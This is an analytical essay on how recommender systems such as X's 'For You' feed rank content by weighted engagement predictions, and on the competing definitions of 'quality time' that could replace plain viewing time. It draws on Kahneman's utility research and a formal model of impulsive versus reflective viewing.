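# Defining quality time as a goal for recommender systems

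## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from far more than anyone could look through. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X all use one to fill the home page, the feed or the queue of upcoming videos. Their owners can see what a viewer does, such as clicking, watching for forty seconds, liking, replying or sharing, but not whether a video did the viewer any good. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement, and the large feeds mostly put first the items that a statistical model predicts will get the most of it.

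Quality time is time on a platform that was worth spending, by a standard that someone has to specify. It often coincides with engagement, as when a viewer watches a good lecture to the end. Anyone who wants a recommender to better handle the cases where the two differ has to know which part of the system defines its goal.

X (formerly Twitter) offers the clearest public view. In January 2026 it published code for its default "For You" feed. No other major social network has done this, according to *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), though the researchers in that article doubted that outsiders could learn much from the code. PPC Land reported at the time that the release left out the weights X gives to different kinds of engagement. X added them on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).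 Some parts are still private, including the systems that use Grok, xAI's language model, to predict whether a post breaks X's rules (Kumari, 2026, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

### From millions of posts to thirty-five

When someone opens the app, X's servers load that person's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow, then collect candidate posts from two main places. Thunder, a store of recent posts held in memory, supplies posts from accounts the person follows. Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. X (2026) describes this search in its documentation as a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the user and their history into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. The search then selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's, as measured by a dot product (multiply the two lists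 entry by entry and add up the results). This comparison is rough, but it takes little enough computation to run over millions of posts.

A post that isn't selected at the retrieval stage can't be shown, however good it is, so choosing what retrieval selects for is already part of setting the recommender's goal. In October 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a new retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, along with a ranking model that better predicts viewing time, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

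Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that X adapted from Grok. The model uses the user's history to estimate how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. X's documentation from May lists fifteen actions. Eleven are broadly positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, viewing a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling on the post, and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author, and reporting the post. The August code makes finer distinctions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the code, counts about sixty predictions, including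 whether the user will copy the link or send the post by direct message, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

The ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates. The system keeps 50 of a few thousand candidates, runs a last check for things like spam and gore, and shows about 35.

### The value formula

Sixty probabilities don't make a ranking. To put posts in order X needs one number for each, and it gets that number by multiplying every prediction by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

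score = Σ weight × P(action)

This weighted sum is the value formula. Antipov gives fifteen of the sixty or so weights in the August code, and the figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to the post | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or sends by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares in the ordinary way | 2 |
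| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports it has already collected. When the numbers came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would never affect the order. Copying a link is also less likely than a like, though by a smaller factor, so it also needs a larger weight.

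The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at X set the weights, and in doing so they decide what the feed is for. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by someone who follows the user and whom the user follows back. This boost lifts only the posts that the model expects the user to answer, so it leads to more conversation. Platforms revise such choices often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out when Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, and the August weights may not last long either.

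A company usually decides whether to adopt a change to its recommender by running an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with everybody else. It then has to decide which difference between the groups counts as an improvement, which again requires it to define the recommender's goal.

The recommender then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 percent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Another step spreads out similar posts. These rules make the feed more varied, but they don't measure whether the posts were worth reading.

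### A repair guide against a quarrel

A small invented case shows how the arithmetic plays out. Let a video platform use the formula

score = P(like) + 4 × P(share) + 0.01 × expected seconds of viewing

and let it choose between a guide to repairing a washing machine and a film of two strangers quarrelling in a car park. For a certain viewer the model predicts a 5 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a share and 120 seconds of viewing for the guide. For the quarrel it predicts 2 percent, 2 percent and 200 seconds.

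| | Like | Share | Viewing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Quarrel | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

The recommender shows the quarrel first. Viewing time makes up more than nine tenths of both scores, so the order doesn't change even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like the guide. If the other weights stayed the same, a like would have to count 28 times as much as it does now for the scores to be equal. Without viewing time in the formula, the quarrel would still score higher, 0.10 to 0.09, because of its shares.

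The invented weights aren't far from real ones. On X an ordinary share counts four times as much as a like, just as here, and a second of viewing counts 0.008 of a like where the example has 0.01. Put the two videos through X's weights for those three responses and the quarrel wins by 0.85 to 0.525. (A real score has dozens more terms, so this is a sketch of the proportions and no forecast of what X would show.)

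The penalties would probably not reverse this order. To close the gap, the quarrel's predicted chance of being reported would have to exceed the guide's by about 1 in 720. If reports are a thousand times rarer than likes, a typical chance for the quarrel would be 1 in 50,000, which lowers its score by less than 0.005. The negative weights can push down a post that a viewer is unusually likely to object to, but they have very little effect on one that the viewer will watch to the end and see no value in afterwards.

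Suppose the viewer watches the quarrel for three minutes and never scrolls down to the guide. The platform adds the three minutes to her history, which shapes what retrieval finds for her next time. The next version of the model also trains on logs like this one. X says it has removed every hand-built feature from its system and relies on the transformer to learn relevance from sequences of engagement. The log contains nothing about the guide because she never saw it, so the data doesn't show whether she would have used it to fix her washing machine the next morning.

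X makes some allowance for posts without a track record. When a post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, the system can lift it to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed to see how people react, which it still measures by engagement.

### Choice as evidence of preference

The formula assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. If she watched the quarrel and skipped the guide, then she preferred the quarrel, whatever she might say about her evening if asked. On this view, engagement is direct evidence of value to the user. A more cautious engineer would call it a proxy, a quantity we measure because we can't measure another one directly. A proxy can be useful without being right every time, but it has to rise and fall with the quantity it stands for. The exceptions matter more as a system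 optimises more heavily for the proxy.

People sometimes reply to posts because they are angry. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. Its first author, Ziv Epstein, says, "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it." His co-author Michael Bernstein objects that platforms treat every kind of engagement as a desire for more of the same. X's weights on blocking and muting show that it doesn't go quite that far, but it gives an angry reply the same weight of 5 as a grateful one.

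### Why platforms rank this way anyway

Ease of measurement is a serious argument for using engagement signals, though Epstein means "easy to measure" as a criticism. Each session produces dozens of signals without anyone filling in a form, and they concern this user and this post, whereas a panel of experts could only say whether a post is good in general. The signals also arrive within seconds, so a team that changes a weight on Monday can have readable A/B test results by the end of the week. Predicting a like is a well-defined problem, and the team can check the prediction against the next day's log, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a post was "worthwhile".

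A platform that overrides what people choose replaces their judgement of quality with somebody else's. Few users would want that on politics or religion, and even on lighter subjects it can be snobbery. Engagement also benefits people other than the viewer. Likes and replies are most of what unpaid authors get for their work, so a feed that produced fewer of them might soon have fewer posts to show.

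The strongest evidence comes from experiments that removed the ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which a sample of consenting users was moved from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent about 20 percent less time on Facebook and about 10 percent less on Instagram than the comparison group, and were less active on both. An earlier Facebook test, from 2018, found only a 3 percent drop in time spent, but it had run for just ten days, time spent was still falling, and the company's own count of interactions was already down by about 20 percent.

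In the 2020 experiments, users who were moved to a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. This is evidence against blaming engagement ranking for everything bad in a feed.

These experiments are old, the companies have since rebuilt the systems they tested, and the results support a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from them. Newest-first is a weak baseline. It puts whatever a busy page posted a minute ago above a close friend's news from this morning, so almost any sensible ranking should beat it, including one built on quality. The experiments don't compare engagement weights with better weights. They also measured time and activity rather than retention, which is whether users come back over later days, weeks or months. The companies ultimately care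 mostly about retention and will give up some engagement to get it. YouTube, for example, accepted fewer clicks when it moved to ranking by watch time in 2012.

In the summer of 2023, researchers switched on the algorithmic feed for US users of X, and those users' political opinions moved to the right by roughly 0.08 to 0.12 on a standardised scale, one of the researchers told PsyPost. The effect is small, but a log of likes and time spent would not have revealed it.

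X still presents time as its measure of success. Alongside the October 2026 changes, Musk posted a chart of the seconds users spend on the site each day and said the total was reaching new highs almost daily. Tom's Guide noted that nobody had independently verified the figures, and that Musk gave no evidence separating the new models' effect from that of other changes. Even a verified rise would not show what people were watching. In the invented case, every viewer who gets the quarrel instead of the guide adds 80 seconds to the total.

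## Choosing a definition of quality time

The viewer in the invented example watched a quarrel for three minutes and never reached the guide that would have helped her repair her washing machine. Most people would say she could have spent those minutes better, but they might mean different things. She may not have enjoyed the quarrel much while she watched it. She may have felt afterwards that it was a waste. She might have turned it down if she had thought about it calmly beforehand. Her washing machine still doesn't work, and she could have gone to bed instead of watching. Each complaint implies a different standard for quality time, and a platform needs different evidence for each.

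Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin explained in *Back to Bentham* (1997) why a record of her choices can't settle the matter. They distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, and economists infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person living through it, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Anyone who relies on revealed preference assumes they can learn all they need to know about experienced utility from decision utility.

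Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which one he uses. An observer with only a log of his breakfasts would conclude that he liked the toasters equally.

### Enjoyment while watching, satisfaction afterwards

If quality time means enjoyment in the moment, the ideal evidence is a continuous record of how the viewer feels. Kahneman and colleagues call this instant utility, and they worked out how to add it up over a longer stretch. They start from three conditions. Adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment better never lowers the total. Swapping one period for another with a higher total raises the total of the whole. Together these conditions imply that

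total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt, with v(0) = 0

where u(t) is the feeling at time t, zero is the neutral point, and v is a function that never falls as u rises. Good minutes count for the total, bad minutes count against it, and their order makes no difference. Researchers can get a rough version of the record by having people move a slider while they watch, or by prompting them with a beeper during the day.

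This standard tends to give low scores to difficult or sad content. A lecture on linear algebra may be a struggle to follow for most of its length, and a good documentary about a famine ought to be upsetting, so both could score below a mildly amusing prank. Kahneman and his co-authors offered their method for cases where someone has already decided, as a separate value judgement, that experience is the right test, and they didn't claim that pleasure is all that matters. Using experience as the test is easier to defend for comedy than for news.

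Asking people afterwards is much easier, as with a star rating. But people don't remember an experience by adding up its moments. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers watched sixteen short clips without a plot, half of them pleasant (a coral reef, for example) and half unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The viewers moved a knob to show how they felt throughout, then judged each clip as a whole. The average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted these judgements well, with correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. After controlling for that average, the length of the clip was almost uncorrelated with the judgement (0.06 and −0.02).

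People can even remember the worse of two experiences more favourably. In another experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, though it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more. People might likewise remember a dull video more favourably if it has a strong ending. But these episodes were brief, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with discomfort, so people could remember an evening of assorted videos differently.

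Remembered satisfaction is a faulty measure of enjoyment, but it is also part of what people gain from an experience. Kahneman and his co-authors count a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as one outcome. Similarly, a viewer who is still laughing about a sketch a week later has gained more from it than the enjoyment she felt while watching.

### What the viewer would choose on reflection

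People can enjoy something, remember it fondly and still wish they did less of it. Someone trying to stop gambling may love watching poker streams but want none in his feed. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful definition of these reflective preferences, which it calls "considered preferences". They are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Its example is online outrage, which many users complain about but keep engaging with, perhaps because they underestimate how much it harms them over time, lack better options or give in to an impulse.

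The evidence for this definition is what people say before they open the app about what they want from their time, which settings they choose, and whether they stand by a choice after seeing the alternatives. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has observed a person choosing with perfect information and perfect self-control. The analyst has to guess what the viewer would want under those conditions, and the analyst's own tastes can easily influence the guess.

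People also make mistakes when they are calm. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes two errors people make when forecasting their own experience. They underestimate how far they will get used to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. For example, a woman planning her week on Sunday afternoon thinks about how much she'd like to know more history and overlooks how tired she will be on Wednesday night, when a comedy would do her more good than a history lecture.

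### Later effects and lost alternatives

A fourth standard judges a video by what happened afterwards, such as whether the washing machine ran, the student passed or the cook made the dish, regardless of what the viewer thinks of the video. These outcomes are compared with those of similar people who didn't see the video, since some of them will have fixed their machines anyway. Kahneman and colleagues argue for giving early and late moments equal weight when judging an experience as a whole. Applied to viewing, this would make a benefit next month count for as much as the same amount of pleasure tonight. Many economists would discount the later benefit, but Kahneman and colleagues object that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

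Judging time only by its later effects would give most entertainment almost no value, which can't be right, because a joke can be worth hearing without improving anyone. The standard also requires someone to decide which effects count as improvements, and this is hard when the effects are less straightforward than a repaired appliance. For example, it is unclear whether a viewer who becomes more active in politics is better off. A platform would also have to learn a good deal about people's lives to find out, perhaps more than they would want it to know.

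The last of the five standards is improvement on what the viewer would otherwise have done, or value minus opportunity cost. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building YouTube's recommender, wrote in YouTube's 2021 account of the system that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been watching others that taught him a language or improved his cooking. Sleep is a more obvious alternative, but a platform that compares its videos only with each other cannot discover that the viewer should have stopped watching.

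To estimate opportunity cost, a researcher can ask people what they would have been doing otherwise, or run an experiment that takes the app away from some of them and see what they do instead. The answer varies by person and by hour. A clip that is a good use of ten minutes at a bus stop may be a bad one at two in the morning. This standard can't stand alone either, because it compares viewing with an alternative and needs one of the other four standards to value both. It can also make a platform look better than it is, because almost any video is an improvement for someone who is lonely and has nothing else to do, including someone whose friends have stopped going out because they are at home watching videos.

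### The unit

Even a platform that chose a standard and could measure it perfectly would still have to decide what to add up. Suppose a viewer can choose between a 40-minute quarrel, a 10-minute repair guide and a 90-minute film, and would rate how good a typical minute of each video was from 1 to 5.

| | Minutes | Rating | Minutes × rating | Minutes × (rating − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 40 | 2 | 80 | −40 |
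| Repair guide | 10 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Film | 90 | 4 | 360 | 90 |

Ranking by rating alone puts the guide first and the quarrel last. Multiplying each rating by the minutes spent puts the quarrel ahead of the guide, 80 to 50, despite her low rating, because the quarrel lasted four times as long.

The product is the wrong measure because it leaves out the rest of her evening. Suppose she has 90 free minutes and anything else she might do is worth 3 a minute, so an evening without any of the videos would give her 270. Watching the guide and spending the other 80 minutes on something else gives her 50 + 240 = 290. The quarrel gives her 80 + 150 = 230, and the film gives her 360. Subtracting the 270 she could have had anyway leaves gains of 20, −40 and 90, the figures in the last column.

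These results depend heavily on the value of the alternative. In a waiting room, where the alternative is worth only 1 point a minute, the quarrel and the guide tie at 40 points. If she could be having dinner with friends, worth 4.5 points a minute, the film leaves her 45 points worse off and only the guide is still worth watching, with a net gain of 5 points.

Star ratings are also a problem because the scale has no zero. In the integral above, a neutral minute adds nothing and a bad minute reduces the total. On a scale from 1 to 5, even the worst minute adds 1, so a two-hour video that the viewer hates throughout scores 120, well above the guide. Treating 3 as neutral and subtracting it would give the same figures as the last column, but only by coincidence, because the alternative she gave up may have been much better than neutral.

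Counting minutes also makes little sense for benefits that don't grow with time. A five-minute guide that gets the machine running is better than a ten-minute guide that does the same, but if both get the same rating, the five-minute guide gets half the score in both of the last two columns. A more sensible score would give the repair a single value and subtract the value of the alternative use of the time. If the repair is worth 60 points and the alternative is worth 3 points a minute, the ten-minute guide scores 60 − 30 = 30 and the five-minute guide scores 60 − 15 = 45.

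### What companies announced and what they measured

The large platforms have been changing their measures of success since at least 2012. They usually announced these changes by talking about value to the user, but most of the figures they published alongside the announcements didn't measure that value.

YouTube was the first to choose a definition, announcing that from March 2012 it would rely mainly on time watched. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to recommending television shows by how many people had briefly flipped to them while channel surfing. A later post on the YouTube blog added that the aim was to lengthen the whole viewing session, so a video also earned credit for the viewing that followed it. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were "happier with the content they've found", but it reported only less clicking and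 more watching, and nobody had measured happiness. Goodrow later put the immediate fall in views at 20 percent. The change did address a real fault in ranking by clicks, since a misleading thumbnail can attract a click but can't easily keep someone watching for twenty minutes.

The switch also boosted videos that made some employees uneasy. Bergen, a journalist who wrote a history of YouTube, reports that videos of people unpacking toys surged afterward, and that staff came to think of them as sugary snacks. Later in 2012 the company began a project known internally as "Nutritious and Delicious". It considered giving some videos or channels a "goodness score" that would raise them in the rankings, and teams drew up plans for 30 percent of watch time to come from nutritious videos. The project faded out without producing a company-wide measure. Google's preoccupation with its own social network,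 Google Plus, and competition from Facebook were major reasons, but staff also got stuck on what "nutritious" meant and who should decide. One former executive told Bergen that when people can't work out how to measure something, they pretend it doesn't exist.

In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) report that, according to a spokeswoman, YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It judged satisfaction by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, so every signal she named except surveys was still a form of engagement. Unnamed insiders told Bergen and Shaw that the company had introduced a measure called "quality watch time" within the previous two years but hadn't yet settled how it worked. YouTube declined to comment on the measure. The insiders also described a second new measure, total time on the site including reading and writing comments,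 which is unrelated to quality.

The clearest definition YouTube has given is of "valued watchtime". According to Goodrow, this is the time people spend on videos they give four or five stars in a survey, with a model predicting the answers of everyone who wasn't asked. (Bergen says three stars are enough. The difference matters because many people give three stars to something they wouldn't have missed.) In the example above, valued watchtime would be 0 for the quarrel, 10 for the guide and 90 for the film. This excludes the quarrel, but the film still counts for nine times as much as the guide, and the measure ignores what the viewer gave up to watch. Goodrow explains how YouTube checks its predictions against real survey answers, but doesn't say how much of the site's watch time is valued or whether that share has risen. Bergen reports that YouTube accepts some loss of total watch time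 to increase valued watchtime.

Facebook (2018) announced with its annual results in January 2018 that it had begun showing fewer viral videos so that people's time would be "well spent", echoing a slogan popularized by Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. As evidence, the company said it had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, which Digital TV Europe's *Facebook usage time down 5% following updates* (2018) gives as a fall of 5 percent. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the figure showed how committed the company was. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the figure whether the lost hours were the worst ones or the best.

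Facebook then built into its feed a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which, despite its name, was a points score for engagement such as likes and comments. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company drew it up in late 2017, when users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that Facebook staff warned in internal documents that the change was making the platform angrier and that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, sent to a Facebook executive in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post listing things white people are supposedly guilty of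 saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the site's pieces on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. One publisher's complaint proves little about the whole feed, but it is consistent with the staff's warnings.

X has had the most ambitious slogan. In January 2024, Elon Musk was promoting plain user-seconds, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion, saying it was the hardest metric to game (Robison, 2024, *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*). A year later, he wrote in a post reproduced by Social Media Today that the goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", because too much negativity was increasing user time but not unregretted user time. With this goal, Musk came close to a reflective standard and conceded that time and value can diverge. He didn't explain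 how X would distinguish regretted seconds from others. Among the weights Antipov listed from the August 2026 code, the nearest to a measure of regret is the penalty for a post that the user is likely to mark "not interested", but people often regret time spent on things that interested them.

The models Musk announced in October 2026 predict viewing time and which posts people will finish, but neither prediction distinguishes time people regret from time they don't. The daily user-seconds Musk charted alongside the models also include time people regret. X hasn't disclosed how widely it has deployed the models or how much weight they carry, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

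### Who decides what is good for people

In 2012, YouTube's staff got stuck on whether they should score videos for goodness, among other questions. One objection is that a company that does this is telling adults what they ought to like, when its engineers know very little about any one viewer's life. Someone who watches toy videos for an hour may be a designer, a grandfather looking for a present, or a person who finds them soothing after a night shift. The company also profits from the result and isn't accountable to voters, and opinions about which videos are good for people tend to follow education and class. On this view, going by what people do is at least respectful, and platforms should leave improvement to the viewers.

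Ranking by engagement is also a choice of standard, and viewers didn't make it. When YouTube decided in 2012 to give watch time more weight than clicks, it changed what hundreds of millions of people saw, based on its own idea of a good video. X decided to count a reply as much as ten likes. A feed with room for 35 posts has to favour some posts over others, and even showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post all day. Lazar and colleagues add that behaviour shows only what people choose among the options they notice, and the recommender has already picked most of those options. So a platform can't justify its ranking by saying that it merely follows its users.

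I think that reply works, as far as it goes.

Engagement is not a neutral standard, but that doesn't entitle a platform to replace it with any standard it likes. The objection is strongest for later effects, where the company would have to decide what a better life looks like, and weakest for reflective preference, where the viewer supplies the standard. Lazar and colleagues want each user to have a description of their own preferences that they can read and correct. Musk's post of January 2025 also promised "easy ways" for users to adjust their feeds, according to MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'*. Such controls help only to a limited extent, because few people use them and the platform still has to choose a default for everyone else.

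Some overrides have little to do with the viewer's own good. Goodrow writes that people may report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them anyway. Tubefilter (2021) reported that, in answer to a user's question, he ranked satisfaction second in the system, after "responsibility". He defends this partly by arguing that most viewers don't want such material. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. But this doesn't justify withholding recommendations from the minority who do want it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its recent videos. Its audience was satisfied, so the case for demoting it rests on harm to other people.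 A platform can openly make that case for limiting what it recommends, without claiming that the channel's fans were dissatisfied.

A reasonable working definition of quality time for a viewer is time she would still choose to have spent, on calm reflection and knowing what else she could have done with it. Enjoyment, remembered satisfaction and later benefits are all evidence for that judgement, and she would weigh them differently for a comedy than for a repair guide.

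## How longer viewing can mean less value

A platform could adopt that definition sincerely and still make its viewers' evenings worse, because most of what it knows about them is how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' good and treats longer sessions as a sign of success. The model deliberately leaves out advertising revenue, but the platform still fails its users because it is wrong about why they keep watching.

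A recommender system that relies on viewing time is like a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest absent-mindedly eats them all. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, so even a well-meaning host can make the mistake of refilling it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

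### Two selves and four numbers

The model splits each viewer into two decision-makers. A reflective self looks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and wants to leave once the visit is no longer worthwhile. An impulsive self reacts only to the item that has just ended. If that item appealed to it, the viewer goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. Four numbers describe how a feed affects her:

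- v is the average value of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the opportunity cost of the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective interest continues.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next.

Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness", after the word for food that is hard to stop eating.

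A session starts with a phase in which she wants to be there. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). She gains v from each item and gives up W to watch it, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). Impulse makes no difference in this phase because both selves want to continue.

Then her interest runs out. Further items bring her nothing but still cost W each, and she leaves after the first one that doesn't hook her. The last item she wanted may already fail to hook her, in which case she leaves at once. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p), at a total cost of pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives

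expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self sees this coming and she never opens the app.

### The same nine videos

Suppose a video is worth 2 to her while she is interested, the alternative is worth 1, and she stays interested after each video with probability 0.8.

| Feed | q | p | Expected videos | Expected net value |
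|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some impulse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most she will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer interest, no impulse | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In the first four rows, she gets the same five videos she wanted. Impulse only adds unwanted videos, each of which reduces the value she gets by 1. In the last row, the platform has found videos that hold her interest for longer, so all nine are worth watching.

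A team that lengthened the average session from five videos to nine would report the same success whether the change cut the value of a viewer's visit from 5 to 1 or raised it from 5 to 9. Measuring the average more precisely, or running the A/B test on more people, wouldn't show which had happened.

If the model held exactly, an analyst could tell these two cases apart from the spread of session lengths, but this wouldn't work for every pair of feeds, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. With v = 4 and W = 1, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives her a net value of 14, while a feed with the two chances swapped gives her 2, even though the sessions look identical in the logs.

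### Rising use and sudden quitting

If the platform adjusts only p, sessions get longer as p rises, until the value of a visit falls below zero and she stops visiting. The longest sessions the platform can get from her therefore have zero net value to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any feed where v is greater than W and only p changes. In the example, it happens at p = 5/6, with ten videos. At p = 0.84, she would expect 5.25 unwanted videos after her five good ones, for a net value of −0.25, so she quits and watches none.

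The platform would see steady growth and then lose one of its heaviest users. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the ones who used them most.

Real viewers have different things to go back to, so they wouldn't all quit at the same point. The paper therefore suggests counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay. We can test how much that helps with 1,000 hypothetical viewers whose alternatives are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 per video, with v and q as before.

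| p | Viewers who visit | Videos per visitor | Total videos | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 8 | 6,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.9 | 214 | 14 | 3,000 | 321 |

Videos per visitor is the worst guide to value because it rises throughout the table. Total viewing also rises at first. The number of visitors is a better guide, but it falls late. At p = 0.5, a fifth of the value is gone and nobody has left. The viewers who remain at p = 0.9 are those with the least else to do, so a platform that studied only its active users would miss the people whose behavior best reveals the problem.

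### When impulse and value rise together

A platform should not always lower p. A livelier presenter, for example, can make a history video both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting value rise with p, so that v = v₀ + ap, where a is the value gained per unit increase in p.

With v₀ = 2 and a = 0.8, and the other numbers unchanged, her visit is worth 5 at p = 0, 6 at p = 0.5 (six videos), and 4.2 at p = 0.8 (nine videos). Its value falls to zero near p = 0.9 (about 13.6 videos). A platform that lengthens her sessions therefore helps her up to p = 0.5 and harms her beyond it, but it can't identify that turning point from session lengths alone.

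The peak lies at

p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/a)

provided that a is larger than W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here. Otherwise the added enjoyment never makes up for the unwanted videos, and value falls from the start. (The paper states the result as if there were always a peak above p = 0, but its proof includes this condition.)

Longer sessions can also be worse for the viewer when she isn't acting on impulse. Suppose a concise repair guide has v = 5 and q = 0.5, so she watches two parts on average and gains 8. A padded series has v = 2 and q = 0.8, so she watches five parts on average and gains 5. She wanted to watch every part of the padded series because she needed to get to the end, but the concise guide would have served her better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest sessions can be worse for her than the best available feed only if it has a higher p or holds her interest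 for longer with items that are worth less.

They also prove that maximising session length is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, v stays within 0.1 of 2, and sessions on the best feed average five videos, then she loses at most about 1.2 in value when the platform maximises length. This supports maximising engagement for some kinds of content, but the platform can't observe p or v, so it needs other evidence to know whether its content meets these conditions.

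### Asking viewers and changing the interface

One source of evidence is a survey at the end of a session. Suppose the platform asks people how worthwhile their visit was and plots the answers against the number of videos they watched. On the feed with q = 8/9 and no impulse, a session of t videos is worth t on average, so the line rises. On the feed with p and q both at 0.8, the average is 1 whatever the length, so the line is flat. A platform with honest answers could therefore distinguish the two feeds that both average nine videos. (The line is exactly flat only because v is twice W and p equals q. In general it eventually rises if q is larger than p and eventually falls if p is larger.)

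However, a rising line doesn't mean that the platform should make sessions longer. At p = 0.5 the line still rises, because people in long sessions have mostly stayed interested for longer, but moving everyone from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 cuts the average value from 4 to 1. To detect this drop, the platform has to survey both groups in an A/B test and compare their answers.

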